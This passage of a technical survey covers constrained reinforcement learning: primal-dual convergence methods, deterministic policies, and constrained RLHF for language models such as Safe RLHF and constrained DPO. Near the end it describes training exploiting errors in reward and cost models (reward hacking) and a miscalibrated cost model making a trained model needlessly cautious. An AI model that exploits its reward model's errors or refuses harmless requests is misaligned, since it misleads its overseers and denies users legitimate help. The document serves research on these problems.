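and the solution is x = 1/2 with λ = 1. A gradient step moves x in proportion to λ − 1 and moves λ in proportion to −(x − 1/2). On a graph of x against λ, this step is at right angles to the line towards the solution, so it always leads slightly further away. With step size η, each round multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), as long as neither variable reaches a bound. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5 per cent per round, and the path spirals outwards.

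In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) use the same product of two variables to explain why ordinary updates fail. They also trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Averaging the learning curves over several training runs made them look stable, but in a single run the robot alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground.

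### Regularising the policy and the multipliers

One remedy is to change the Lagrangian so that its solution attracts the updates. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, add two terms with a small weight τ:

L_τ(π, λ) = L(π, λ) + τ H(π) + (τ/2) Σ_i λ_i².

H(π) is the policy's expected discounted entropy. The policy maximises L_τ and the multipliers minimise it, so the last term pulls the multipliers towards zero. In each round, both change with the same step size η:

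π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) exp(η q_w(s, a)), with w = r − Σ_i λ_i c_i − τ log π_k,
λ_i ← (1 − ητ) λ_i + η (V_i(π_k) − d_i).

The method also keeps each multiplier between zero and a cap, and every action's probability above a small floor.

The entropy bonus breaks the ties between the robot's actions. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the best response gives each action a probability proportional to exp(w/0.1), where w is its weighted reward. The best multipliers move from 1.25 and 1 to about 1.265 and 1.028. At these values, the weighted rewards are 0 for waiting, −0.088 for driving fast and −0.139 for the short cut. The unique best response is to drive fast with probability 0.25, take the short cut with probability 0.15 and wait with probability 0.60, which is the optimal mix. In most problems the bonus shifts the policy slightly, but it leaves the robot's policy unchanged because the two limits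 already determine all three probabilities.

The bonus also makes the robot less sensitive to errors in the multipliers. With multipliers of (1.2, 1), it drives fast 79 per cent of the time instead of always, but this is still far from 25 per cent.

The quadratic term introduces an error of its own. At the solution of the regularised problem, any multiplier strictly between zero and its cap satisfies

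V_i(π) − d_i = τ λ_i,

so every limit with a positive price is broken by a small amount. With both terms at τ = 0.1, the robot drives fast 28.2 per cent of the time and takes the short cut 16.4 per cent of the time. Its strain is 1.126, its nuisance is 1.102, and it earns 2.51, more than any policy within the limits can. With τ = 0.01, the excesses fall to about a tenth of these.

A designer can compensate by planning with stricter thresholds. If the robot's thresholds were 0.874 and 0.897, the regularised solution would be the optimal mix for the original limits of 1. Ding and colleagues prove that, for a small enough target error, tightening the threshold by a suitable margin makes the late policies fully satisfy the original constraint.

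Reducing τ also slows learning. In Szepesvári's example, with a quadratic term of weight τ added for each variable, the distance to the solution shrinks only if η is below about 2τ, so a smaller τ requires smaller steps. To come within ε of both the optimum and the limit, Ding and colleagues set τ in proportion to ε² and η in proportion to ε⁴. The distance to the regularised solution shrinks by a factor of roughly 1 − ητ per round, so the method needs about 1/ε⁶ rounds, ignoring logarithms, and halving ε multiplies that number by about 64.

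Müller and colleagues let the cap on the multipliers grow as ε shrank, which forced τ down to ε². Tran and colleagues show that τ can be much larger, in proportion to ε. Slater's condition bounds the multipliers at the regularised solution, so the violation τλ_i shrinks in proportion to τ. For a learner that must explore a finite CMDP, this change and a tighter analysis reduce the number of episodes needed from about 1/ε¹⁴ to 1/ε⁶.

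### Optimistic updates

A second remedy changes the gradient step instead of the Lagrangian. If g_k is the gradient in round k, an optimistic method moves along 2g_k − g_{k−1}, which is what the next gradient would be if the latest change repeated. In Szepesvári's example with η = 0.1, the distance to the solution eventually shrinks by about 0.5 per cent per round, whereas under ordinary steps it grows by about the same amount. Close to the solution the gradient barely changes, so the correction vanishes and does not change the point the method converges to.

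Using optimistic steps only for the multipliers would allow any standard algorithm to train the policy. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that this can fail, because the policy and the multipliers may circle the solution forever. Their method, ReLOAD (Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Ascent-Descent), therefore uses optimistic steps for both. With neural networks, it keeps a copy of the previous critic and evaluates the current and previous critics on the same batch of data, because the difference between gradients from two different batches would mostly reflect the change of data.

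Their convergence proof covers a version that updates occupancy measures directly, for any number of costs, but not the version that updates policies. Ding and colleagues prove convergence for an optimistic method that updates policies. The error shrinks by at least a constant factor in every round, so the number of rounds needed to reach an error of ε grows only with log²(1/ε). The proof assumes that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often and that the process can start in any state. The constant factor depends on the problem and may be very close to 1. With γ = 0.9 and three actions, the theorem also requires a step size below about 0.00008.

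Ding and colleagues tested every method with a step size of 0.1. The ordinary primal-dual method kept oscillating, and its last policy violated the constraint. The regularised and optimistic methods both ended with policies that satisfied the constraint, and the optimistic one achieved a slightly higher reward. PID control of the multiplier barely oscillated but ended with a much lower reward.

Moskovitz and colleagues tested ReLOAD on larger problems. In one game, an agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball but may spend only a little time on the left side of the screen. With the ordinary method, the agent alternated between breaking the limit to catch balls on the left and ignoring those balls. With ReLOAD, it learned to stay on the right until the last moment, then move left to make the catch. On the walking task with a height limit, the robot trained with ReLOAD learned to move forward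 on its knees.

Moskovitz and colleagues then assembled five simulated control tasks. On all five, ReLOAD finished with a higher score, measured as reward minus a weighted penalty for violations, than the alternatives, which included PID control and training with a fixed multiplier set to the average that earlier agents had learned. The result for the fixed multiplier fits the theory, since training with the right weight need not produce the right policy. But they chose these tasks because standard agents oscillate on them, and they leave experiments with more constraints to future work.

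### The augmented Lagrangian

The entropy bonus breaks ties by changing the problem. The augmented Lagrangian, a classic method from constrained optimisation, breaks them with a penalty that vanishes at the solution. In the notation used here, Lu and colleagues maximise

L_β(π, λ) = V_r(π) − Σ_i [ max(0, λ_i + β(V_i(π) − d_i))² − λ_i² ] / (2β),

where β is a positive constant. As long as λ_i + β(V_i − d_i) is positive, the term for cost i equals λ_i(V_i − d_i) + (β/2)(V_i − d_i)². This is the ordinary Lagrangian term plus a quadratic penalty for missing the threshold in either direction.

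At the robot's optimal multipliers, 1.25 and 1, every policy has the same ordinary Lagrangian. The augmented version with β = 1 separates them.

| Policy | Ordinary Lagrangian | Augmented Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Always drive fast | 2.25 | −2.25 |
| Always take the short cut | 2.25 | −6.25 |
| Optimal mix | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The optimal mix is now the only best response, and the multipliers and the policy are unchanged. This holds for any positive β, because the augmented value equals 2.25 only if both costs are exactly at their thresholds, and only one policy achieves that.

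However, maximising L_β no longer amounts to solving an ordinary MDP. The policy gradient is the same as for the reward r − Σ_i p_i c_i, with weights p_i = max(0, λ_i + β(V_i(π) − d_i)), but these weights depend on the policy's own costs and so change with the policy. The β(V_i(π) − d_i) term acts like the proportional term in PID control. Standard policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO can still make the updates if they recompute the weights as the policy changes.

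In each outer round, Lu and colleagues' method solves this problem approximately, to within an error that shrinks like 1/t² in round t. It then changes λ_i by β/2 times the difference between the cost and its threshold, raising λ_i if the cost is above the threshold and lowering it if the cost is below. If the cost is so far below the threshold that its weight is zero, the method halves λ_i instead. A larger β enforces the limits more strongly but makes each round's problem harder to solve.

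The problem is concave in the occupancy measure, though not in the action probabilities. By standard theory, about 1/ε² outer rounds then bring the last policy within ε of the optimum and within ε of satisfying every limit. Including the work inside each round, the method needs about 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations. On a small grid problem, it converged smoothly while a primal-dual method oscillated. On larger simulated control tasks, it scored about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, so its advantages there are more in theory and simplicity than in performance.

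### Guarantees compared

The table lists the main results, omitting logarithmic factors unless the whole bound is logarithmic. Here ε is the permitted error in both the reward and the costs.

| Work | Guarantee | Costs | States | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and colleagues, 2023 | Last iterate converges, without a general rate | Several | Finite | Updates occupancy measures |
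| Ding and colleagues, 2023, regularised | 1/ε⁶ rounds | One | Finite, or many with a simple policy class | Exact values, or small estimation errors |
| Ding and colleagues, 2023, optimistic | log²(1/ε) rounds | One | Finite | Exact values, unique optimal state distribution |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | Strong regret and violation of order √T, nothing on the last iterate | Several | Finite | Known slack ρ |
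| Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024 | 1/ε⁴ samples | One | Possibly infinite | Sufficiently flexible policy class |
| Zuo and colleagues, March 2026 | Nearly constant strong violation, strong regret of order T^(5/6), last iterate in 1/ε⁶ episodes | Several | Finite | Shrinking safety margins |
| Lu and colleagues, May 2026 | 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations | Several | Finite, or many with a simple policy class | Accurate solution of each inner problem |
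| Tran and colleagues, September 2026 | 1/ε⁶ episodes | Several | Many, with suitable features | Reuses all past data |

The rates measure different things. One round with exact values can correspond to a great many episodes, so the logarithmic rate does not mean that a robot could learn from a few trips. The known lower bound for learning from samples is about 1/ε², far below most of these results.

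Ding and colleagues write their analysis for one constraint and say that it extends readily to several. Lu and colleagues nevertheless count support for several constraints as an advantage of their own method. A later proof by Tran and colleagues supports the claim that regularisation extends to several constraints, since it covers the same kind of update with any number of cost functions. Their bound grows with the fourth power of the number of constraints, though the true growth may be much slower.

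Most work on large state spaces restricts the policy to a fixed number of parameters. Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, allow policies as general as neural networks. If the policy class has an approximation error b, their guarantee includes an error of order b^(1/6) that more data cannot remove. For b = 0.000001, this error is 0.1 before constants. Their sampling procedure also restarts the process from a chosen state to try each action there, which is easy in a simulator but not in a physical system.

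Tran and colleagues instead let the learner explore from the usual starting state. They assume that rewards, costs and transitions are linear in known features, or that a suitable class of functions can represent the values. The amount of data needed then depends on the complexity of the features or functions, not on the number of states. The exact regularised update would require storing every past critic, so they fit a compact policy to it after each round. They fit only the differences between actions, because adding the same number to every action's value in a state leaves the policy unchanged. If the learner collects fresh data in every round instead of reusing old data, the bound worsens from 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε¹⁰. In a small artificial problem, the regularised method oscillated much less than the unregularised one.

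An operator who trains in the real world cares about violations during training as well as the final policy. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) addresses both by tightening every threshold at first and relaxing it as the learner's estimates improve. Earlier methods used margins to offset the total violation, which only helps if errors can cancel. Zuo and colleagues choose margins that shrink no faster than the bound on the error in a single episode, so the total strong violation stays nearly constant however long training lasts. The tighter thresholds reduce the reward earned during training. Strong regret grows like T^(5/6), so after a million episodes the average loss is still about 0.1, ignoring constants, compared with 0.001 for a √T bound.

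### Policies that never randomise

Even a last iterate that converges perfectly may still choose actions at random. The robot's optimal stationary policy drives fast at one step in four, and nobody can predict which ones. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Deterministic policies are easier to predict, implement and coordinate among several agents, and they avoid the accountability problems that Szepesvári raised.

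With two constraints, even finding a feasible stationary deterministic policy is NP-hard, as the reduction from Hamiltonian cycles showed. Feasibility is easy to check with one constraint, because minimising the cost is an ordinary MDP. Finding the best feasible policy is still NP-hard, because the problem includes as a special case the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag.

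For example, suppose a robot with a battery budget of 10 units can accept or decline three jobs in turn. The first job has a reward of 9 and uses 6 units. The other two each have a reward of 6 and use 5 units. A randomised policy accepts the first job and then one of the others with probability 0.8, for an expected reward of 13.8. The best deterministic policy declines the first job and accepts the other two, for a reward of 12. Removing the random choice from the randomised policy would leave only the first job, with a reward of 9. An algorithm therefore cannot rely on solving the linear program and rounding the result to find the best deterministic policy.

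McMahan gives a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme for problems with one constraint and a fixed number of steps. Such a scheme comes within any chosen tolerance of the best reward, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in the inverse of the tolerance. It works as follows:

1. Reverse the problem, so that the policy minimises the cost while earning at least a given expected reward.
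2. Add a "value demand" to the state, which is the expected reward that the policy still has to earn.
3. At each step, choose an action and a new demand for every possible next state. The immediate reward plus the average of the new demands must be at least the current demand.
4. Round the demands down to a grid, so that there are only polynomially many, and solve the problem backwards from the last step.

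Choosing the demands in the third step is itself a kind of knapsack problem, because there are exponentially many combinations. The algorithm goes through the next states one at a time and rounds the running total after each one. Rounding affects only the reward, so the final policy meets the cost limit exactly.

For S states, A actions, H steps and rewards of size at most R, the running time for tolerance ε is of order H⁷S⁵AR³/ε³. The scheme requires R to be at most polynomial in the size of the problem, while a second version, which guarantees a percentage of the best reward, requires nonnegative rewards instead. McMahan shows that assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. The result settled a theoretical question that had been open for nearly 25 years, but the bound is far from practical. With 20 states, three actions, ten steps, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 10¹⁷ operations, ignoring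 constant factors.

The policy is deterministic, but it has to keep track of its current demand. It can take different actions in the same state at the same time step if the demands differ. The policy can therefore use random events in the environment instead of randomizing its own actions. It still does not meet a requirement that the robot always take the same action in the same place.

### Limits that must hold at every moment

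Randomizing no longer helps if a cost must never exceed its budget. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study constraints that keep the running total of a cost within the budget at every step of every possible episode. For example, a car cannot run out of fuel halfway, even if the route passes a filling station later.

Such a problem always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. If a randomised policy is feasible, every action it might take must be safe, so a deterministic policy can take whichever of those actions has the highest value. But the policy must keep track of the costs so far, as under the damage budget of Castellano and colleagues.

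If the delivery robot works for 20 steps and may accumulate 20 units of each cost, it can drive fast 5 times, take the short cut 3 times and wait 12 times. It earns 45, or 2.25 per step, so it loses nothing by never randomising. If it works for only 10 steps with a budget of 10 for each cost, it can earn at most 17, by driving fast twice and taking the short cut once. A policy that met the limits only in expectation could earn 22.5.

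These problems are easy because the robot's costs are small whole numbers, so the running total of each cost can take at most 21 values. McMahan and Zhu add the running totals to the state and solve the result as an ordinary MDP. The method is efficient when the costs have few digits, but in general the number of possible totals can grow exponentially.

With two or more such constraints, finding any feasible policy is NP-hard. Suppose a robot must load parcels of given weights one by one into its left or right pannier, and each pannier can carry at most half the total weight. A feasible policy exists only if the parcels can be split into two groups of equal weight, and deciding whether they can is a classic NP-hard problem. Accepting a lower reward does not help, because the budgets themselves are hard to meet, so McMahan and Zhu relax the budgets. Their polynomial-time algorithm finds a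 policy that earns at least the best feasible reward and exceeds each budget by at most a small chosen amount, provided the largest possible cost is not too large compared with the size of the problem or the budget.

### Training with noise and deploying without it

When actions are continuous, such as speeds or steering angles, a deterministic policy may not have to give up any reward. For example, suppose the machine that earns √a and has a cost of a at speed a has a cost limit of 0.25 instead of 0. At a constant speed of 0.25, it earns 0.5. If it chooses between speeds of 0.15 and 0.35 with equal probability, it has the same expected cost but earns only 0.489 on average. Randomising never helps here, because the reward rises more and more slowly with speed.

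A learner still needs some randomness to discover which speeds are better. In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Montenegro and colleagues train a deterministic policy with random noise added to its actions or parameters, then switch the noise off for deployment. They prove that the last iterate converges to the best deterministic policy if following the gradient cannot leave the policy stuck at a poor solution and certain other conditions hold.

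Switching off the noise also changes the costs. If the machine's cost were a² instead of a, its expected cost would fall from 0.0725 when alternating between 0.15 and 0.35 to 0.0625 at a constant 0.25. If the cost were √a, it would rise from 0.489 to 0.5, so a policy that just met its limit in training would exceed that limit once deployed. The change is small if the noise is small and the costs vary smoothly with the action, but an operator should measure the costs again without the noise. The delivery robot has no action halfway between driving fast and waiting, so it cannot use this method to avoid randomising.

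## 2023 to 2026: several reward and cost models in language model training

A constrained problem may require a randomized policy, and language models already are randomized because they sample their words. The state is a user's prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. Most of the theory treats the whole answer y to a prompt x as a single action, so the problem has one step and no discounting, and the language model is the policy π(y | x).

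Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of answers. Researchers train a reward model r(x, y) to predict these choices, usually by assuming that a person prefers y to y′ with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). They then train the language model to earn a high score without drifting too far from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage. With costs added, the problem is to

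maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref), subject to E[c_i(x, y)] ≤ d_i for every cost i.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over prompts, and β > 0 sets the strength of the drift penalty.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used helpfulness as the reward and harm as the single cost. Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Workers agreed with each other on 69.0 per cent of helpfulness judgements and 66.5 per cent of safety judgements, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

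The cost model learned from both the harm rankings and the safety labels. Rankings alone cannot determine a threshold, because adding 10 to every score leaves all the comparisons unchanged. The labels set the threshold at zero, so harmful answers should score above zero and safe ones below.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint for every answer separately, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead. They updated the multiplier on a logarithmic scale:

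ln λ ← ln λ + α λ (V_c − d),

where V_c is a moving average of the cost scores. This keeps λ positive but makes small multipliers slow to respond. With α = 0.04 and a violation of 1, a multiplier of 1 grows by 4 per cent per update and a multiplier of 0.1 by only 0.4 per cent.

"Safe RLHF" (2023) trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Before the second and third, researchers looked for prompts that still drew harmful answers and added them to the data. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points above the original for helpfulness and 238 above it for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 89 and 80 per cent of comparisons.

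The improvement cannot all be attributed to the constraint, since every round also added new prompts, comparisons and score models. A more direct test compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. With weights of 5 or more, or 0.5 or less, the model did well on one goal but poorly on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave better results, but GPT-4 evaluations still favored Safe RLHF.

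*BeaverTails* (2023) introduced a dataset with separate helpfulness and harm labels and reported an early run of the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same multiplier update for models that take images as well as text.

### Limits on the reward models themselves

A reward model only approximates human judgement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how optimizing too strongly for a reward model's score can make answers worse. To avoid the cost of human ratings, they used a second, fixed reward model as the ground truth.

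In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to stop training from raising reward scores past the point where text quality starts to fall. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one score for similarity to a reference reply and another for matching its intent, such as asking or informing. As either score rose, an average of other text-quality measures first improved and then fell. They call this turning point a "proxy point". Because the two scores are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two proxy points found separately.

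Their most successful version makes staying close to the reference model the objective and requires each score to equal a target, its proxy point. The multiplier for an equality constraint can have either sign, so a score acts as a reward below its target and as a cost above it. This version did slightly better than one that only required the scores to reach their targets, and both beat training with fixed weights. Moving the targets 10 per cent up or down made the results worse.

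Finding the targets takes several training runs or a search during a single run, and both methods need some access to the true standard. The experiment used only two scores and a small model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the method as a baseline with one learned reward model, and chose the most conservative of several estimated proxy points.

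### Why the right multipliers select the policy

The drift penalty removes the ties that made multipliers insufficient for the delivery robot. For fixed multipliers, let w(x, y) = r(x, y) − Σ_i λ_i c_i(x, y) be the weighted score, and define

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(w(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the reference model with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its score. Taking logarithms gives w = β log(π_λ/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the penalised score of any policy π, for one prompt, gives

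Σ_y π(y | x) w(x, y) − β KL(π, π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π_λ).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is zero when π = π_λ and positive otherwise, so π_λ is the only maximiser.

Under Slater's condition, the solution of the constrained problem still maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers. Only one policy maximises it, so that policy is the solution. The entropy bonus in earlier methods also broke ties between policies, but it changed the problem being solved, whereas the drift penalty is already part of the problem here.

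For example, suppose the reference model refuses a request half the time and answers it in full the other half. A refusal has reward 0 and cost −1, a full answer has reward 2 and cost 1, and the average cost may not exceed 0. The optimal multiplier is 1, and the table gives the probability of a full answer.

| Multiplier | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | No drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1 |
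| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0 |

A weak drift penalty still selects the right policy at the right multiplier, but a small error in the multiplier then matters much more.

The result also implies that, when drift is the objective, exact training with the optimal multipliers held fixed would lead to the solution. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that it may not, and that this partly explains why learned multipliers did better than fixed weights. In Safe RLHF, too, a fixed weight equal to the optimal multiplier should give the same policy as a learned one. The advantage of learned multipliers in these experiments must therefore come from the coarse choice of fixed weights or from how training proceeds.

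### What remains true for a neural network

A neural network may be unable to represent π_λ exactly, and training may stop short of the best policy it can represent. By the equation above, if a model's penalised score is ε below the maximum, its average divergence from π_λ is exactly ε/β. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the divergence is 0.1. If costs lie between −1 and 1, Pinsker's inequality then guarantees only that the model's average cost is within 0.45 of the average cost under π_λ. The right multipliers therefore lead close to the right policy only if training gets very near the maximum or the drift penalty is strong.

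Training must also find the multipliers, and updating them along the way can make the policy oscillate. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) applies optimistic updates to a problem with several constraints and several rewards combined by fixed weights. Each round first predicts the next policy and multipliers. It then returns to the starting point and updates the policy using the predicted multipliers, and the multipliers using the predicted policy.

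The last iterate provably converges to the solution if the algorithm can choose any probability for each answer. For neural networks, it converges to a neighbourhood of the solution whose size depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. The suggested step size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of constraints, so it is a third as large for nine constraints as for one.

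Li and colleagues motivate the method with an example that spirals outward, as Szepesvári's does, but has no drift penalty. The penalty damps the spiral, so ordinary updates can also converge if their steps are small enough. The case for optimistic updates is therefore strongest when β is small.

### Training directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the closed form to avoid training a separate reward model. With a single reward, the closed form gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison between them. The language model's own probabilities can therefore replace the reward, and ordinary supervised training on the comparisons is enough.

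Constraints complicate this, because people compare answers on helpfulness and on harm but nobody compares them on r − λc. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) trained reward and cost models to generate the missing comparisons. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, found a way to do without both. They first use DPO to train a model π_r on helpfulness alone. The policy for multiplier λ is then π_r reweighted by exp(−λc/β), so the difference in cost between two answers is

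c(x, y) − c(x, y′) = (β/λ) [ log(π_r(y | x)/π_λ(y | x)) − log(π_r(y′ | x)/π_λ(y′ | x)) ].

The second stage uses this formula to fit π_λ to the harm comparisons. The method trains two models, whereas Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model.

In the version with a guarantee, the algorithm reruns the second stage for each new multiplier and estimates the average cost from a sample of answers labeled by people. After K rounds, the lost reward and the constraint violation are of order 1/√K, plus errors from limited data. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, although each multiplier has a unique best policy.

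The experiments use two simpler versions. One keeps λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the other starts from the model for λ = 2 and adapts λ for 20 training steps. On Safe RLHF's test prompts, the fixed version with λ of at least 2 matched or beat every competitor except the final Safe RLHF model, which needs much more memory. Du and colleagues write that adapting λ improved the results considerably, but the scores in their tables don't fit this claim.

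| Version | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, threshold 1.4 | 2.5 | −12.3 |
| Adaptive, threshold 1.495 | −3.0 | −10.0 |
| Adaptive, threshold 1.5 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| Adaptive, threshold 1.6 | −5.6 | 1.7 |
| Fixed, λ = 3 | 10.6 | 0.1 |

At the threshold they chose, 1.495, the adaptive version scores lower than the fixed one on both measures, with the same score models and test prompts. Raising the threshold by only 0.005 raises helpfulness by 5.7, which looks more like variation between short runs than an effect of the threshold. I would not count this experiment as evidence for adaptive multipliers.

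### Fixed penalty or learned multiplier?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for dropping the learned multiplier, because its guarantees usually cover only an average over training. They instead maximise

V_r − λ max(0, V_c − d),

again with a drift penalty. The weight λ is fixed, but it applies only to the excess over the threshold, so a model within the limit pays nothing.

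According to their theorem, the best policy for this objective earns at least as much reward as the constrained optimum and exceeds the limit by at most ε, provided that λ ≥ R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute value of the reward. This threshold is correct for rewards between 0 and R_max. If rewards can also be negative, as the theorem allows, the rewards of two policies can differ by as much as 2R_max, so λ must be at least 2R_max/ε.

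Strong duality implies that exceeding the limit by v can raise the best reward by at most λ\*v, where λ\* is the optimal multiplier. Any fixed penalty above λ\* per unit of excess therefore outweighs the reward gained, so the best policy stays within the limit. For the delivery robot, a penalty of 2 per unit of excess on each cost selects the optimal mix, whereas ordinary weights of 2 would make it always wait. The designer needs only an upper bound on the multipliers, which Slater's condition provides.

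The two approaches are closely related. The penalty λ max(0, V_c − d) is the largest value of μ(V_c − d) for any multiplier μ between 0 and λ. A fixed penalty therefore acts as a multiplier that equals λ when the cost V_c exceeds its limit d and zero otherwise, much like the two-valued multipliers of Stradi and colleagues. If λ is five times λ\*, the penalty has to be active in about one update in five to hold the cost at its limit.

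The choice between a fixed penalty and a learned multiplier therefore depends mostly on training dynamics. A fixed penalty reacts at once and needs no multiplier learning rate, but noise in the estimated average cost can switch it on or off. A learned multiplier changes smoothly but can overshoot. The designer can also read from it how much reward a slightly looser limit would gain, which helps when there are several limits to reconsider. With a drift penalty, the exact maximiser of the Lagrangian at λ\* also solves the constrained problem. Pandit and colleagues' theorem likewise assumes an exact optimum, so their claim that a Lagrangian method cannot match their guarantee is too strong.

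In the paper's human evaluation on 1,172 prompts, the new model won 59.5 per cent of comparisons with Safe RLHF on harmlessness and 54.4 per cent on helpfulness, counting ties as half. But the new model was trained with a different cost model as well as a different penalty, so these comparisons cannot separate the two effects. Nobody has yet shown, in an experiment that changes only the penalty, that either kind trains better language models.

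### Adjusting scores while the model answers

Retraining a model for every new limit is expensive. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the model unchanged and use the multiplier to choose among its answers. For one cost, the closed form gives the dual function

D(λ) = β E_x[ log E_y exp((r(x, y) − λ c(x, y))/β) ] + λd,

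where the answers y come from the reference model. Its slope is the threshold minus the average cost under π_λ, and its second derivative is the average variance of the cost for a given prompt, divided by β. The function is therefore smooth, without the kinks of the robot's dual function. Chittepu and colleagues sample several answers to each of a small set of prompts, score them and find λ by repeated halving.

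The simplest way to use the result is best-of-N sampling, in which the model generates N answers and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc. On two models with about 3 billion parameters, values of λ below the calibrated one violated the limit, and values above it reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. As measured by the learned score models, best-of-N sampling with the calibrated λ gave the best trade-off among methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF did better overall.

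The multiplier is exact only for sampling from π_λ, although Chittepu and colleagues also treat it as exact for methods that choose among whole answers. Best-of-N, for example, follows a different distribution. In the example with two answers, a multiplier of 0.9 and β = 1 should give a full answer 55 per cent of the time. Best-of-4 gives one 94 per cent of the time, because it picks the full answer whenever one appears among the four. At a multiplier of 1.1, best-of-4 gives a full answer 6 per cent of the time. An operator should therefore measure the average cost of the selected answers and not rely on the calibration alone.

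Other methods adjust the probability of each token as the model generates text. Chittepu and colleagues describe the multiplier in these methods as a heuristic, because the exact adjustment would have to account for every possible continuation.

Their sampling guarantee is also very loose. When β is 1, the multiplier is at most 1, and rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, it takes about 240 million answers per prompt to bring just one of the guarantee's error terms down to 0.1. The bound allows for rare answers that dominate the exponential average, a problem that worsens as β shrinks.

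### What a limit on the average allows

A limit on average cost can allow many harmful answers. In the two-answer example, the optimal policy meets its limit exactly, yet half its answers are harmful. Safe RLHF used a stricter threshold of −3 in its last two rounds. If the lowest possible score were −10, this threshold would still allow up to 70 per cent of answers to be harmful, with scores just above zero. The trained model gave far fewer harmful answers than that, though the constraint did not guarantee this.

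What an average cost means depends on the scale of the cost. With costs of 0 or 1, like those of Roy and colleagues, the average is the share of harmful answers. Pandit and colleagues use scores between 0 and 1, so an average of at most 0.05 means that at most 10 per cent of answers can score 0.5 or more. The average is also taken over prompts, so adding cooking questions to the training mix lowers it without making any answer to a dangerous question safer, and an attacker will not choose prompts from that mix. Pandit and colleagues criticise Safe RLHF for lacking guarantees on individual answers, but their own constraint is also on the average.

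Chittepu and colleagues note that a limit on expected cost can miss rare but severe failures. As alternatives, they cite a 2025 method with a high-confidence safety guarantee and a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

These limits all apply to a cost model's scores, and training favours answers whose cost the model underestimates. Underestimating an answer's cost by e multiplies its weight in the closed form by exp(λe/β). With λ = 1, β = 0.1 and e = 0.5, the factor is about 148. A cost model can therefore look accurate on answers from the reference model and be badly wrong about the answers that the trained model tends to produce. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same effect for reward models, where strong optimisation turns small errors into systematic exploitation.

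A cost model that marks safe answers as unsafe can make the trained model needlessly cautious. Pandit and colleagues collected Safe RLHF's answers to 1,000 prompts and found that its cost model marked only 94 as safe, although human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe. The cost model reacted to words such as "dangerous" even in refusals. They attribute the errors to training on rankings, which forces the cost model to score one of two harmless answers as worse. Five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above zero, which marks it as unsafe. They train their own cost model only on safe and unsafe labels.

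Dai and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar experiment. Harmlessness improved much less when they used a plain safety classifier as the cost than when they used rankings and labels together. The two teams used different data and test prompts, so the better design may depend on whether the main problem is harmful answers or unnecessary refusals.

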